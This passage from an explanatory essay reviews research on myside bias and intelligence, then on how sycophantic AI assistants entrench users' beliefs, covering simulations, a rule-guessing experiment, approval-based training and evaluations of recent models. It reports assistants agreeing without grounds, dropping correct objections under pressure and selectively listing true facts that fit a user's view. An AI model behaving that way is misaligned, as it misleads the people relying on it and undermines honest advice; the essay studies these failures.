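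Perkins also measured how training affected the reasons students gave. Two semesters of a high-school debate class, in which the teacher stressed both sides, added one own-side reason per essay and no other-side reasons. A year of law school changed neither count significantly. A four-week course that he and his assistants designed, with exercises in finding reasons against one's own position, roughly doubled other-side reasons, from 1.2 to 2.3. Two groups of students with different average IQ scores gained about equally. The course drilled the skill the test measured, so the gain may not have carried over to arguments outside the classroom, but the debate class drilled a similar skill without the same result.

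People give more balanced reasons when they have not made up their minds. Perkins recruited 39 adults who were making a hard personal decision, such as whether to change jobs. On that decision, 56% of their reasons favoured the option they were leaning towards, compared with 71% on the nuclear freeze.

### "No less biased" and "more biased"

Other psychologists returned to Perkins's question from the late 1990s, and most found that bias was unrelated to intelligence. In 2003, Maggie Toplak and Keith Stanovich asked university students to write arguments for and against proposals such as making students pay the full cost of their education. The students wrote more for the side they agreed with, but the size of that imbalance did not depend on their cognitive ability. This result may differ from Perkins's because Toplak and Stanovich asked for both sides from the start, while Perkins let participants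 write whatever occurred to them.

Paul Klaczynski and colleagues asked people to criticise badly designed experiments, some of which supported their opinions and some of which contradicted them. People with better verbal ability wrote better criticisms of both kinds. They were also harsher on the experiments that contradicted their opinions, by about the same margin as everyone else.

Stanovich and Richard West made the bias harder to notice by showing each person only one version of a problem. Some American students read that a German car was eight times more likely than a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash, and that the United States was considering a ban. About 78% supported the ban. Other students read that the dangerous car was American, the Ford Explorer, and that Germany was considering a ban. Only 51% supported that ban, though both versions used the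 same crash statistic, which was actually the Explorer's. Students in the top half for intelligence favoured the American car just as much as the bottom half did. Stanovich and West also found biases on 15 other issues, including smokers playing down the dangers of second-hand smoke. The bias was no smaller in the more intelligent half on any of the 15.

Nearly all of these participants were university students, and a sample with few people of low ability can hide a real correlation. The studies could therefore have missed a modest tendency for intelligence to either reduce or increase bias.

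Intelligence does help when people are told to put their beliefs aside. For example, if all things that are smoked are good for the health, and cigarettes are smoked, then cigarettes are good for the health. The conclusion is absurd but follows from the premises, and people of higher cognitive ability are better at seeing this when told to treat the premises as true. In the car problem, nobody warned the students that their nationality might affect their answer, and ability made no difference. Perkins's interviews fit this pattern too. Able people seem capable of arguing against themselves but no more inclined than others to do so unprompted.

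These later studies found that intelligent people are no less biased than others, which is surprising because intelligence predicts better performance on most mental tasks. But none found that they are more biased, so any argument that assistants are especially dangerous for intelligent users has to rest on how those users use them.

### Do able people notice their own bias?

An intelligent person with an ordinary amount of bias could still protect herself by recognizing it and asking a colleague to check her work. The bias blind spot, the tendency to think oneself less prone to bias than others, makes her less likely to do so.

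In 2012, West, Meserve and Stanovich studied the bias blind spot, the tendency to see oneself as less biased than others. They described various biases and asked participants how prone they and the average person were to each one. Participants rated themselves as less biased than others on every item. The gap was larger among those with higher scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test and higher self-reported scores on the SAT, the American college admission test. People with a large blind spot were generally not less biased, since they did about as well as others on tests of the biases themselves.

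*The New Yorker* covered the study under the headline "Why smart people are stupid". A commenter in the LessWrong forum thread *the new yorker article on cognitive biases* objected that West and his colleagues had said nearly the opposite about bias in general. They wrote that most cognitive biases are weaker in people of higher ability, and that people's blind spot about their own biases is an exception.

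Later work supports the link between ability and the blind spot but suggests it is small. In *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022) measured ability with a short test of verbal, numerical and spatial puzzles instead of self-reported SAT scores. The correlation between puzzle scores and the blind spot was 0.20 in both of their experiments, which had 653 and 404 North American adults, so differences in ability accounted for about 4% of the variation in the blind spot. An earlier study by Scopelliti and colleagues had found no link with verbal SAT scores and a slight negative one with mathematics scores.

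The correlation has a different source in each experiment. In the first, high scorers rated themselves as less biased than low scorers rated themselves, and the two groups rated other people about the same. In the second, the two groups rated themselves the same, but high scorers rated other people as more biased. Only the first pattern looks like overconfidence among high scorers. High scorers in the second experiment also had some grounds for confidence, since they were less prone to three of the six biases tested. However, the size of a person's blind spot was unrelated to how biased that person was on those three.

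Mandel and colleagues suspect that the blind spot is partly a product of the questionnaire. Participants read that people tend to show a certain bias, then rate the average respondent. If they believe the description, they should give a fairly high rating. But they learn nothing about themselves in particular, so their self-ratings could fall anywhere on the scale. The data from the first experiment fit this account: 74% of participants rated other people above the midpoint, about half rated themselves above it, and the self-ratings varied much more. Cognitive ability clearly doesn't give people much insight into their own bias, but the evidence that it makes the blind spot worse is weak.

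### Debaters who persuade themselves

Counting the reasons people produce doesn't show whether producing them changes what they believe. This is hard to find out in ordinary life, because people mostly argue for things they already believed. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) avoided this problem by studying four international debating tournaments, where a random draw decides who argues for and against the motion.

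The study covered 473 debaters from 58 countries and 19 motions. Most were students, and the debaters averaged more than two years' experience. In each round they heard the motion and learned their side, prepared for 15 minutes without looking anything up, and then debated for about an hour. They are the nearest human equivalent to an assistant that can argue for anything, except that they have their own beliefs, which arguing can affect.

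The debaters answered three kinds of question just before each debate and again just after it. They estimated the probability that a factual statement that favored one side was true. For a motion regretting the European Union's freedom of movement, the statement was that more than 35% of British people in a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages in the Schengen Area, the zone of passport-free travel. They also estimated the probability that their side would do better in most of the other rooms, which kept their opinion of their own talent out of the answer. Finally, they divided money between a neutral charity and one whose cause matched one side of the debate.

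To discourage debaters from simply cheering for their side, the researchers paid for accuracy on the two probability questions. Each answer gave a chance of winning a cash prize:

chance of winning = 1 − (R − r/100)²

Here r is the percentage the debater reported, and R is 1 if the statement was true and 0 if it was false. A debater who thinks a statement is 70% likely and says so wins with probability 0.91 if it is true and 0.51 if it is false. By her own estimate, her average chance of winning is 0.79. That average is highest when she reports the probability she believes, and it drops to 0.75 if she says 90% instead.

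Before the draw, the two sides held the same factual beliefs. After 15 minutes of preparation, debaters arguing for a motion gave the facts that favoured it a probability 7.2 percentage points higher than their opponents did. The gap in confidence was 5.9 points. Both gaps are modest, at about a quarter of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely answers vary. The two sides did not reliably differ in how much money they gave to charity. Laboratory studies of self-persuasion have found effects about five times as large on average, perhaps because researchers choose topics that will produce an effect and journals prefer to publish studies that find one.

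Hearing the other side for an hour did not undo the shift. The factual gap narrowed to about 5 points and the confidence gap widened to about 8, though the researchers consider neither change sizeable. Afterwards, the debaters counted more arguments for the other side than they had before, which shows they had been listening. Disagreement between left-leaning and right-leaning debaters also shrank. Hearing the opposing case therefore seems to have softened the debaters' earlier opinions but not the ones they picked up from their assigned role.

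Raising the prize from 5 to 50 euros made no significant difference either, which suggests the debaters were reporting what they had come to believe rather than just staying loyal to their team.

Schwardmann and colleagues attribute part of the effect to preparation. Someone who spends fifteen minutes looking for reasons on one side will find more reasons for that side, and may forget that she never looked for any on the other. This can happen even if she has no wish to believe the motion. Yunhao Zhang and David Rand draw that distinction in the title of a 2025 paper, *Self-persuasion does not imply self-deception*. Debaters may still benefit from believing their own case, since those whose beliefs happened to match their assigned side got higher marks from the judges.

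For the argument about able users, the most useful comparison is among the debaters. The more experienced and successful ones changed their factual beliefs less than the others did, but their confidence shifted no less. Skill at arguing did not protect them completely, but these results do not suggest that it made them easier to persuade. The tournaments had no group of poor arguers for comparison, but the effects were much weaker than in the laboratory, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that skilled arguers are especially at risk.

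Preparing a case gave the debaters a new belief, but the analyst already believed her forecast, so her case could entrench that belief. She also did not prepare the case herself. If people persuade themselves by searching their own memory for reasons, reading a finished list might affect her less. If they are persuaded because they have seen only one side, the list could affect her just as much, and after a minute of reading rather than fifteen minutes of preparation.

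### People who reflect more judge news better

Gordon Pennycook and David Rand have made the strongest case that thinking mostly helps people judge accurately. In *Lazy, Not Biased* (2019), they asked 3,446 online workers to rate the accuracy of true and false news headlines. People with higher scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test were better at telling the true headlines from the false. They were also less willing than others to accept false headlines that suited their politics, the opposite of what we would expect if they had been using their reasoning to protect their politics. The link between test scores and judgments did not depend on whether a headline suited the reader's side. Pennycook and Rand concluded that people fall for false news mainly because they don't stop to think.

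That study is correlational, and people who do well on the test may also know more about the news. A 2020 experiment by Bence Bago, Rand and Pennycook addresses part of this objection. Participants first judged headlines in a hurry while remembering a pattern of dots, then judged them again with no time limit. With time to think, they believed fewer false headlines, whether or not the headlines favoured their party, and about as many true ones as before.

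These results are strong evidence against the view that reasoning generally makes partisans' judgment worse. They apply less to the analyst, because judging a headline is a different task from preparing a case. A reader who sees a headline claiming that the Pope has endorsed a candidate only needs to pause and ask whether that is likely. The points on the analyst's list were all plausible, so a better sense of what is plausible would not have shown her what the list was missing.

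### Reasoning alone and reasoning with others

Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber think psychologists have been testing reasoning in the wrong setting. Their argumentative theory holds that the main function of reasoning is to persuade other people and to judge what they say in return. *Natural born arguers* summarises the theory and describes argument as essentially cooperative, because people have to listen to each other as well as make their case. On this view, myside bias is less of a defect than it seems. If each person in a group looks for reasons on their own side and examines everyone else's critically, the group considers the arguments on each side without anybody having to be impartial. The bias causes problems when a person reasons alone, because nobody else is there to examine their reasons.

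Some of the best evidence comes from a well-known puzzle. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and people must decide which to turn over to check the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule, but most people choose E alone or E and 4. When David Moshman and Molly Geil gave a version of this puzzle to students in 1998, 9% of those working alone solved it, compared with 75% of the groups of five or six who discussed it.

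People also judge arguments more strictly when they think the arguments are someone else's. Emmanuel Trouche, Mercier and colleagues (2016) had participants solve logic problems and give their reasons, then showed them one of their own answers, with its reasons, as if it had come from another person. More than half of those who did not notice the trick rejected the argument, and they were more likely to reject it when the answer had been wrong. Those who rejected their own wrong answers had been able to find the flaw the first time, just as Perkins's students had been able to find objections.

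The debating tournaments fit the theory poorly, since an hour of excellent counterarguments barely changed the debaters' new beliefs. But a debater can't win by conceding a point, and neither side can prove its position on freedom of movement the way someone can prove the answer to the four-card problem. Exchanging arguments probably works best when people disagree, want the right answer and are free to change their minds. The analyst's meeting on Monday could have met those conditions. Her colleague had good reason to look for errors in her forecast, and he might well have found the problem with the bus passengers if she had brought him her model on Friday instead of preparing to beat him.

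## How a rational reasoner can also become entrenched

People can favour evidence for their own side even when they don't care which side is right. Suppose a woman is 90% sure that her town's new speed cameras have reduced accidents, and she reads about a study whose method gives the right answer 80% of the time. Her confidence that this study is right should depend on what it found.

Suppose there are 100 towns she is equally sure about. If her confidence is justified, the cameras have reduced accidents in 90 of them, and 72 of the 90 studies done there correctly find a reduction. In the other 10 towns the cameras have done nothing, and 8 of the 10 studies correctly find no reduction. Altogether, 74 studies find a reduction, and 72 of those are right (97%). The other 26 find none, and only 8 are right (31%). So she should think the study is 97% likely to be right if it supports her view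 and 31% likely if it contradicts it.

A neighbour who is 90% sure that the cameras have done nothing should rate the same studies the other way round. If a psychologist asked both people to rate one of the studies, their ratings would differ by 66 points. Both could have reached their ratings without wanting the cameras to succeed or fail, but the psychologist might blame the gap on stubbornness or party loyalty.

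The woman also learns from the study she distrusts. After reading that the cameras did nothing, she should lower her confidence in them from 90% to 69%, because 18 of the 26 studies with that result are wrong. In *Bayesian or biased?*, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand describe a similar result from a 1987 experiment by Kunda. Women who drank a lot of coffee were more critical than other people of research linking heavy coffee drinking in women to a disease, but they still raised their estimates of their own risk substantially. Harsh judgments of evidence are therefore a poor guide to whether people have learned from it.

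Using prior beliefs in this way does not entrench anyone. Before the woman opens the study, she has a 74% chance of rising to 97% confidence and a 26% chance of falling to 69%, which averages out to the 90% she started with. She would become entrenched if she used her prior belief twice. After using it to conclude that the unwelcome study has only a 31% chance of being right, she might treat the study's method as one that is right only 31% of the time. A finding from a method that is usually wrong is evidence for the opposite conclusion, so she would end up 95% sure of the cameras, more than before she read evidence against them. She could make this reasoning mistake without wanting either conclusion to be true.

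### Do able people rely more on what they already believe?

Getting from 80% to 31% takes some thought. A reader who just accepts the 80% will rate welcome and unwelcome studies equally, and so will look even-handed. If able people are more likely to work out the 31%, they will look more biased than others because they have reasoned more thoroughly.

*Rethinking the Link Between Cognitive Sophistication and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2021), by Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, reports three studies that adjusted for what participants already believed about the issue. Members of opposing parties usually hold different factual beliefs, so an experiment that sorts people by party cannot easily separate loyalty from prior belief. After the adjustment, political identity still affected how people judged new information, but the effect was no larger among people high in "cognitive sophistication",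 which these researchers usually measure with the Cognitive Reflection Test. The influence of prior beliefs did grow fairly consistently with sophistication.

These are correlations, and people who do well on such tests differ from others in many ways. Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2023) varied the amount of thinking directly in *Reasoning about climate change*. In two experiments, Americans rated how much they agreed with six short arguments, three for human-caused climate change and three against. Much as in their headline experiment, the researchers distracted some participants and limited them to 28 seconds per argument, while others could think for as long as they liked.

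Extra thinking brought people's judgments closer to their prior beliefs, but it did not increase the effect of party once the researchers accounted for those beliefs. In the first experiment, participants who accepted climate change agreed with the sceptical arguments about 8 points less when they had time to think, and those who denied it agreed about 13 points more. The same split appeared among Republicans. Extra thinking did not significantly change how people judged the arguments for climate change, perhaps because most had heard them before.

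So time to think moved climate deniers further from the truth, even if they were honestly trying to find it. Bago and colleagues think they probably were, but accept that people looking for excuses to keep a belief would produce much the same data. Their one hint of honest reasoning is that thinking strengthened the influence of prior beliefs most when an argument was unfamiliar. People defending a belief might be expected to show this effect most with familiar arguments. The evidence is thin because nobody measured how attached participants were to their beliefs.

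The pattern also may not hold for every kind of ability, because Stagnaro and colleagues found that numeracy did not change the influence of prior beliefs. Kahan objects to adjusting for prior beliefs because he thinks group loyalty can shape both those beliefs and the weight a person gives to new evidence. If he is right, the adjustment may remove part of the effect researchers are looking for.

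In *Bayesian or biased?*, Tappin and colleagues avoided some of these problems by measuring how far people changed their minds. They asked 501 Americans how likely it was that each of 16 partisan claims was true. After each answer, participants saw the word TRUE or FALSE, which they knew was accurate two times in three. Later they judged all the claims again. Someone who starts at 60% and sees TRUE should move to 75%. People who scored higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test ended up closer to the correct figure, though the relationship was weak.

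Low scorers moved too little on welcome signals and too far on unwelcome ones. High scorers moved further on the welcome signals and less far on the unwelcome ones, which brought them closer to the right amount on both, even though the pattern sounds like bias. The result may not carry over to a conversation, because a one-word signal with a known error rate is much simpler than an argument. It is still some evidence that reflective people are good at combining what they believe with what they have just learned.

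### Motivation to reason and motivated reasoning

Prior beliefs offer one alternative to Kahan's account of motivated numeracy. In *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?*, Glüer-Pagin and Spectre (2024) raise a different objection, which would hold even if the effect had replicated. Kahan's numerate partisan works out the proportions in the gun table only because he dislikes his first impression of it. The threat to his politics prompts the calculation, but he does it correctly, just as he would for the skin-cream table. Kahan defines motivated reasoning as unconsciously adjusting the weight of evidence to serve a goal other than truth. The partisan makes no such adjustment, so his reasoning doesn't fit the definition.

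It is harder to explain why numerate people stop when their first impression is welcome. Kahan and colleagues think these people have no reason to go on because nothing threatens them. But the skin cream table threatened nobody, and many numerate participants did the calculation anyway. The philosopher Neil Levy suggested that able partisans hold back their reasoning when they see that the correct answer would threaten them. Glüer-Pagin and Spectre point out that partisans could not see this without first doing the calculation. They tentatively suggest instead that people avoid calculating on political topics for fear of what they might find, though people who are bad at arithmetic can do that too.

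Their argument succeeds against Kahan's narrow definition of motivated reasoning. A broader definition, such as Kunda's, also covers cases where a wish affects which methods people use, so it counts a partisan who checks only the answers he dislikes as a motivated reasoner even if all his calculations are correct.

However, people can check selectively without any such wish. Suppose someone's first impression of a table is right 80% of the time, and she is 90% sure what a table on this topic will show. Then, as with the speed cameras, a first impression that fits her expectations is 97% likely to be right, and one that conflicts with them is 31% likely to be right. It therefore makes sense for her to spend her effort checking impressions that conflict with her expectations.

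A good reason not to excuse all the errors in these experiments as sensible use of prior beliefs is that participants are asked what a table shows, not whether the claim is true. The answer depends on arithmetic, such as dividing 223 by 298, and views on guns don't change the result. A man convinced that handgun bans fail can still report that the figures favour a ban, and add that he thinks the study is flawed.

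This reply is strongest against people who can do the division. Someone who can't has to guess, and her beliefs about the world are a reasonable guide to what a study would have found. In the study by Maguire and colleagues, participants seemed to answer from what they had heard about COVID-19. The researchers also suspect that the standard design doesn't separate prior beliefs from group identity, though they admit that they arrived at this explanation after seeing their results.

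### Three supporting replies

The woman reading about speed cameras knew how reliable the study was, and nobody had picked it to please her. A person who asks an assistant for evidence often has neither advantage.

Suppose a user thinks that a claim is four times as likely to be true as false, which makes the odds 4 to 1 and the probability 80%. She asks an assistant about it three times, in different words, and gets a supporting reply each time. To work out her new odds, she multiplies the old ones by the likelihood ratio of each reply:

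likelihood ratio = chance of a supporting reply if the claim is true ÷ chance of a supporting reply if the claim is false

If she believes that the assistant supports true claims twice as often as false ones, each supportive reply doubles her odds. Three replies raise them from 4 to 1 to 32 to 1, which takes her confidence from 80% to 97%. But if the assistant would have supported her whether or not the claim was true, its replies are not evidence, and she should still be at 80%. Her arithmetic was correct, but the extra 17 points came from a false assumption about the assistant.

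An assistant may also be sycophantic only some of the time. Suppose it agrees automatically in half its replies, and otherwise supports 80% of true claims and 40% of false ones. Overall, it supports 90% of true claims and 70% of false ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.29. Three supportive replies should raise her odds to 8.5 to 1, or a probability of 89%. Even that is probably too high, because an assistant that gets a question wrong once is likely to get it wrong again when she rewords it.

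The tram analyst had less excuse for being misled, because she had asked for only one side. She needed to ask how good a list the assistant could have written if her forecast were wrong. Tram ridership would have beaten expectations in some cities whatever happened in hers, so the list of those cities was almost no evidence for her forecast. The flaws in her colleague's estimate were slightly stronger evidence, because a sound estimate might have had fewer.

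### Guessing a rule with an assistant's help

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, built a general model of this problem. In the model, a user has seen some initial data, d₀, and gives each possible hypothesis h a probability, p(h | d₀). She picks a hypothesis at random in proportion to these probabilities and tells the assistant which one she picked. An unbiased assistant ignores her choice and gives her an example drawn from the world as it is. With enough such examples, she will settle on the hypothesis closest to the truth.

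A sycophantic assistant instead gives her an example of the kind that would turn up if her hypothesis were true. She doesn't know this and updates as if the example, d₁, came from the world. Batista and Griffiths averaged her new beliefs over all the hypotheses she might have named and all the examples she might have received:

average of p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(h | d₀)

Users' average belief does not change. A Bayesian user expects to see each kind of example as often as her current beliefs predict, and this assistant supplies examples in those proportions, so she can learn nothing from them. But each user keeps receiving examples that fit what she said, and she grows more confident.

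If 100 users each give a claim an 80% chance of being true and talk to this assistant for long enough, about 80 will become almost certain that it is true and about 20 almost certain that it is false, whatever the facts are. The slope that He and colleagues use to detect entrenchment would be zero, because the movements in the two directions cancel out. It would be positive if users always named the hypothesis they thought most likely, as people probably do in real conversations.

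To test the model, Batista and Griffiths recruited 557 people online for a version of the psychologist Peter Wason's 2-4-6 task. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4 and 6 and had to discover the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers must be even. Over three rounds, they told an assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 what they thought the rule was and how likely they were to be right, from 0 to 100. Between rounds, the assistant showed them another sequence that fitted the true rule. Many people guess that the numbers go up by two, which 8-10-12 would confirm and 2-8-14 would disconfirm.

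| What the assistant supplied | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sequences that fitted the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Sequences that broke the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Random even numbers, whatever the guess | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Whatever the unmodified assistant chose | 5.9% | +5.4 |

A fifth group used an assistant that was told to praise their thinking but not told which sequences to show, and 11.8% of the group found the rule.

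People who saw random even numbers were five times as likely to find the rule as those with the unmodified assistant. The unmodified assistant and the one instructed to confirm every guess produced statistically equivalent rates of discovery and levels of confidence. To explain this, Batista and Griffiths suggest that the unmodified assistant may have treated a request for help as a request to check the guess, that its training may have rewarded agreement, or that it may have continued the pattern the user described.

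Sequences chosen to disprove a guess helped less than random ones, and their advantage over the unmodified assistant was only borderline significant. This may be because a sequence can disprove one wrong guess and still fit a similar one. For example, 2-8-14 rules out "goes up by two" but not "goes up in equal steps".

Confidence rose only slightly with the unmodified assistant. The groups differed greatly mostly because better evidence lowered people's confidence and the unmodified assistant did not. The true size of the drop in the random group is uncertain, since 16% of that group never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those who saw confirming sequences.

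The experiment also had no group that worked without an assistant, so it can't show that the assistant amplified a tendency users already had. In Wason's original 1960 version of the task, people made up their own test sequences, and most chose ones that fitted their guess. Without the assistant, users might have misled themselves just as much.

Still, the experiment is good evidence that people can hold on to a mistake without any motive to do so. Participants earned $1.10 for about five minutes of guessing, and the rule, which was about even numbers, had no bearing on their politics or reputation. The assistant also didn't need to give them false information, because every sequence that fitted a guess could also fit the true rule. Batista and Griffiths warn that the effect could be weaker for political and social beliefs, because these are harder to shift, or stronger, because developers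 train assistants heavily to avoid giving offence on such topics. They did not test participants' numeracy or intelligence, so they could not compare able users with others.

### A perfect reasoner and a flattering assistant

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) asked how often a conversation would leave a perfect reasoner almost certain of something false. They wanted to explain cases like Allan Brooks's. After long conversations with a chatbot, he came to believe that he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery.

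Their simulated user starts out undecided between two possibilities, for instance that vaccines are safe or that they are dangerous. Each round has four steps:

1. The user voices one of the two opinions, at random but in proportion to her current beliefs.
2. The assistant privately draws two facts. If vaccines are safe, each fact has a 60% chance of pointing to safety and a 40% chance of pointing to danger.
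3. The assistant reports one fact. When it is impartial, it picks one of the two at random. When it is sycophantic, it reports whatever will most strengthen the opinion she has just voiced, and makes something up if necessary.
4. The user updates her beliefs by Bayes's rule.

The parameter π is the share of rounds in which the assistant is sycophantic. In the first simulations, the user does not know that the assistant is ever sycophantic, so after every reply she multiplies or divides her odds by 1.5, the ratio of 60% to 40%. Chandra and colleagues call it a catastrophic spiral if she becomes at least 99% sure of the false possibility, which takes twelve more replies favoring the false possibility than the true one.

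The simulations covered 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each of eleven values of π, the probability that the assistant is sycophantic in a given round. Catastrophic spirals were very rare with an impartial assistant, but half of all users ended in one when the assistant was sycophantic in every round. Even 10% sycophancy raised the rate significantly. A few misleading replies early on make the user more likely to voice the false opinion, and the sycophantic assistant then gives her more replies that support it. An assistant that made up facts at random, regardless of her opinion, also misled some users, but fewer.

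The researchers then restricted the assistant to true facts. Spirals became less common, but their rate still rose with sycophancy. In the model, when vaccines are safe, an impartial assistant reports a fact that points to danger 40% of the time. A sycophantic assistant that can choose between two true facts will have one that points to danger for a worried user 64% of the time, because both facts point to safety only 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6). A user who has begun to worry will therefore tend to drift further from the truth even though the assistant says nothing false.

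Finally, they told the user exactly how a sycophantic assistant chooses its replies, but not the value of π. She starts by treating every value as equally likely and estimates both π and the truth about vaccines as she goes. This made spirals much less common. With an assistant that could make things up, the rate was still significantly above the impartial baseline when π was between 10% and 50%, but it fell once π reached 60%, because she could easily tell that the replies followed her opinions. After that she mostly ignored them and her belief stayed near 50%, which kept her from believing something false but taught her nothing about vaccines.

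An assistant restricted to true facts misled the informed user more often than one that could make facts up. Chandra and colleagues suspect that she has fewer signs of sycophancy to detect when the assistant selects true facts. They compare this to a result from economics, in which a prosecutor can raise the conviction rate by choosing what evidence to present, even when the judge knows exactly what the prosecutor is doing.

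The phrase "even in ideal Bayesians" makes the result sound stronger than it is. The user in the first simulations calculates correctly but wrongly assumes that the assistant is impartial. A user who starts at even odds and understands her source can rarely become 99% sure of something false, or her confidence would be miscalibrated. Probability theory limits this to at most 1 in 99 conversations, averaged over all the levels of sycophancy she thought possible.

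A warning that users fully understood would therefore prevent most of the harm in this model. Chandra and colleagues emphasise the harm that remains, because a small rate among a billion users is still a lot of people. A real warning would also do less than the model assumes, since users would learn that an assistant may flatter them but not how it picks each reply. Brooks eventually suspected his chatbot of sycophancy but continued to believe what it told him. On the other hand, the simulated user hears only from the chatbot for a hundred rounds, whereas most people also hear from colleagues, newspapers and doctors.

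### What needs a motive, and where intelligence helps

Only the first of the five premises in the argument about assistants, that people reason towards conclusions they want to reach, requires a motive. More capable people could show a larger bias because they apply their prior beliefs more thoroughly. An assistant only has to identify or guess a user's view to supply support for it. That support can strengthen a belief even in someone who has no preference about whether it is true, as long as she treats the selected evidence as a fair sample. The people guessing at the rule had no wishes about the answer, so advice to put their wishes aside would not have helped them.

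In both models, every user reasons equally well, so neither model can show whether assistants mislead able users more than others. They do show where reasoning skill could help: a skilled reasoner is less likely to count her prior belief twice, and she may notice sooner that an assistant's replies follow her own opinions. But she cannot use skill alone to recover the facts that the assistant left out. Knowledge of the assistant also matters, and a user who has heard that a chatbot agrees with everyone is better protected than a more intelligent user who assumes that it is impartial.

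Reasoning skill could even make things worse for someone who trusts the wrong source. In their second experiment, with 1,004 people, Tappin and colleagues asked participants to estimate how accurate the signals were. Most people changed their beliefs by less than their own estimates implied, but those with high Cognitive Reflection Test scores came closer to the full amount. Suppose a cautious user believes that each supporting reply should double her odds, but multiplies them by only 1.2. Three replies will take her from 80% to 87%, while a user who does the calculation properly will go to 97%. If the replies were worthless as evidence, the better reasoner has made the bigger mistake. But the better reasoner may also be the one who thinks of telling the assistant the opposite to see whether it agrees with that too.

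## What assistants supply when users ask for support

An assistant can support a user's view in four ways, and the tram analyst could encounter all of them. The first is agreeing with a stated opinion. She might write that she thinks her forecast is sound and ask whether the assistant thinks so too, and it might say yes without good grounds. The second is giving way under pressure. The assistant might tell her that she has counted existing bus passengers as new riders, then apologise and drop the point when she replies that she doesn't see a problem but gives no reason.

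A user who had forecast high ridership on a new tram line asked an assistant for the best arguments that she was right, and it wrote a one-sided brief. This was not sycophancy, because she had asked for one side. It would have been sycophancy if she had mentioned her forecast and asked what is known about ridership on new tram lines, and the assistant had listed cities where ridership beat expectations but left out those where it fell short.

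The selective list is the hardest of these to catch, because everything on it is true and the user never asked for a selection. She can test a bare "yes" by asking for reasons. If the assistant withdraws an objection, she has at least read it, and if she asked for a brief, she knows it is one-sided.

### Why training on approval favours agreement

After training a language model on a huge amount of text, developers train it further to behave like an assistant. In one common method, people compare replies and choose the better one. A second system learns to predict their choices and scores new replies, and developers then train the assistant to produce replies that score well. If people tend to choose replies that agree with the user, the scoring system will learn to reward agreement, and the assistant will learn to agree. If one reply praises the tram forecast and another raises the objection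 about bus passengers, the person comparing them can't tell whether the objection is right without opening the spreadsheet.

TWiT's *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* (2026) summarises the best-known evidence, a 2023 study by Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic. Raters in the study's preference data were more likely to favour replies that matched the user's stated views. Sometimes both the raters and the scoring systems rated a convincing, agreeable answer above a correct one. Sharma and colleagues concluded that human judgments were probably one cause of sycophancy.

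In April 2025, an OpenAI update to its GPT-4o model made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. The company began to withdraw the update within days. It believed that several changes, including training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had together weakened a signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

### Agreement and pushback in recent models

Developers have reduced sycophancy since then. In its assessment of Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic describes sycophancy as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6, but has a reservation about "wet blanket" responses, roughly the opposite fault. Anthropic has also run an automatic classifier on real conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. According to a passage quoted by Willison (2026), the classifier found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

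The classifier checked whether Claude pushed back, held its position when challenged, gave praise in proportion to merit and spoke frankly. These criteria fit the analyst's first two cases well, but a reply that listed only the successful tram lines might also pass, since it would contain no flattery and no change of position.

In a Stanford-led study published in *Science* in March 2026, eleven models endorsed users' actions 49% more often, on average, than human respondents did, TWiT reports. In earlier work, some of the same researchers gave models moral conflicts told from each side in turn. According to *Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026), the models affirmed both sides in about half of the pairs, which means that in those pairs they sided with whoever was telling the story.

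Mikah Sargent, who presents TWiT's programme on AI, tried a small version of that test on GPT-6 in November 2026. He described a friend who cancelled a birthday dinner at the last minute, once as the friend and once as the person whose birthday it was. GPT-6 blamed the friend both times. When Sargent pushed back as the friend, without adding any facts about the dinner, it still blamed the friend but softened its verdict to "only slightly" more in the wrong. On two factual questions, whether Canberra is the capital of Australia and whether 51 is prime, it held the right answer through three rounds of pressure. These are only a handful of chats, but they suggest that the analyst should be careful when she asks whether her forecast is "reasonable", because that is much more a matter of judgement, like the dinner, than a factual question.

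Assistants give in more often when users press them for longer. Researchers at Texas A&M and the University of Cincinnati had another AI play a stubborn, mistaken user for up to 25 turns, and assistants had yielded in more conversations by the later checkpoints than by the earlier ones. The University of Cincinnati says companies have made substantial changes since that study.

An assistant that changes its answer under social pressure may simply have reconsidered, so a good test also needs a neutral request to reconsider. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the two in six models. They produced clearly different patterns of answers, so reconsideration alone does not explain the changes.

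### How the wording of a question selects the answer

People often ask for one side without noticing. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (2025), by Eugina Leung and Oleg Urminsky, reports 21 studies of how people look things up. Participants chose search terms that reflected what they already believed. Someone who suspects caffeine is harmful, for example, might type "caffeine dangers" instead of "caffeine health effects". The search results matched the narrow terms, and people changed their minds less than they would have after a broader search. The effect appeared with both Google and ChatGPT. People updated their beliefs more when they used a chatbot that Leung and Urminsky had built to give broader answers.

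If the analyst asks why new tram lines so often beat their forecasts, she has already limited the evidence to the successes, and a faithful answer will include only those. If she asked how accurate tram forecasts usually are, the answer would include the failures too. Her narrower question falls somewhere between a request for a brief and a neutral question, because she has asked for one side but may not know it.

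*Confirming Our Biases?* shows how much more an explicit request matters than a stated opinion. Adas and colleagues put 160 yes-or-no prompts on ten topics to six models, ten times each. A model that always followed instructions to support or challenge the user's belief would score 1. A model that ignored them would score 0.5, because it would give the same answer either way and that answer would match the instruction half the time.

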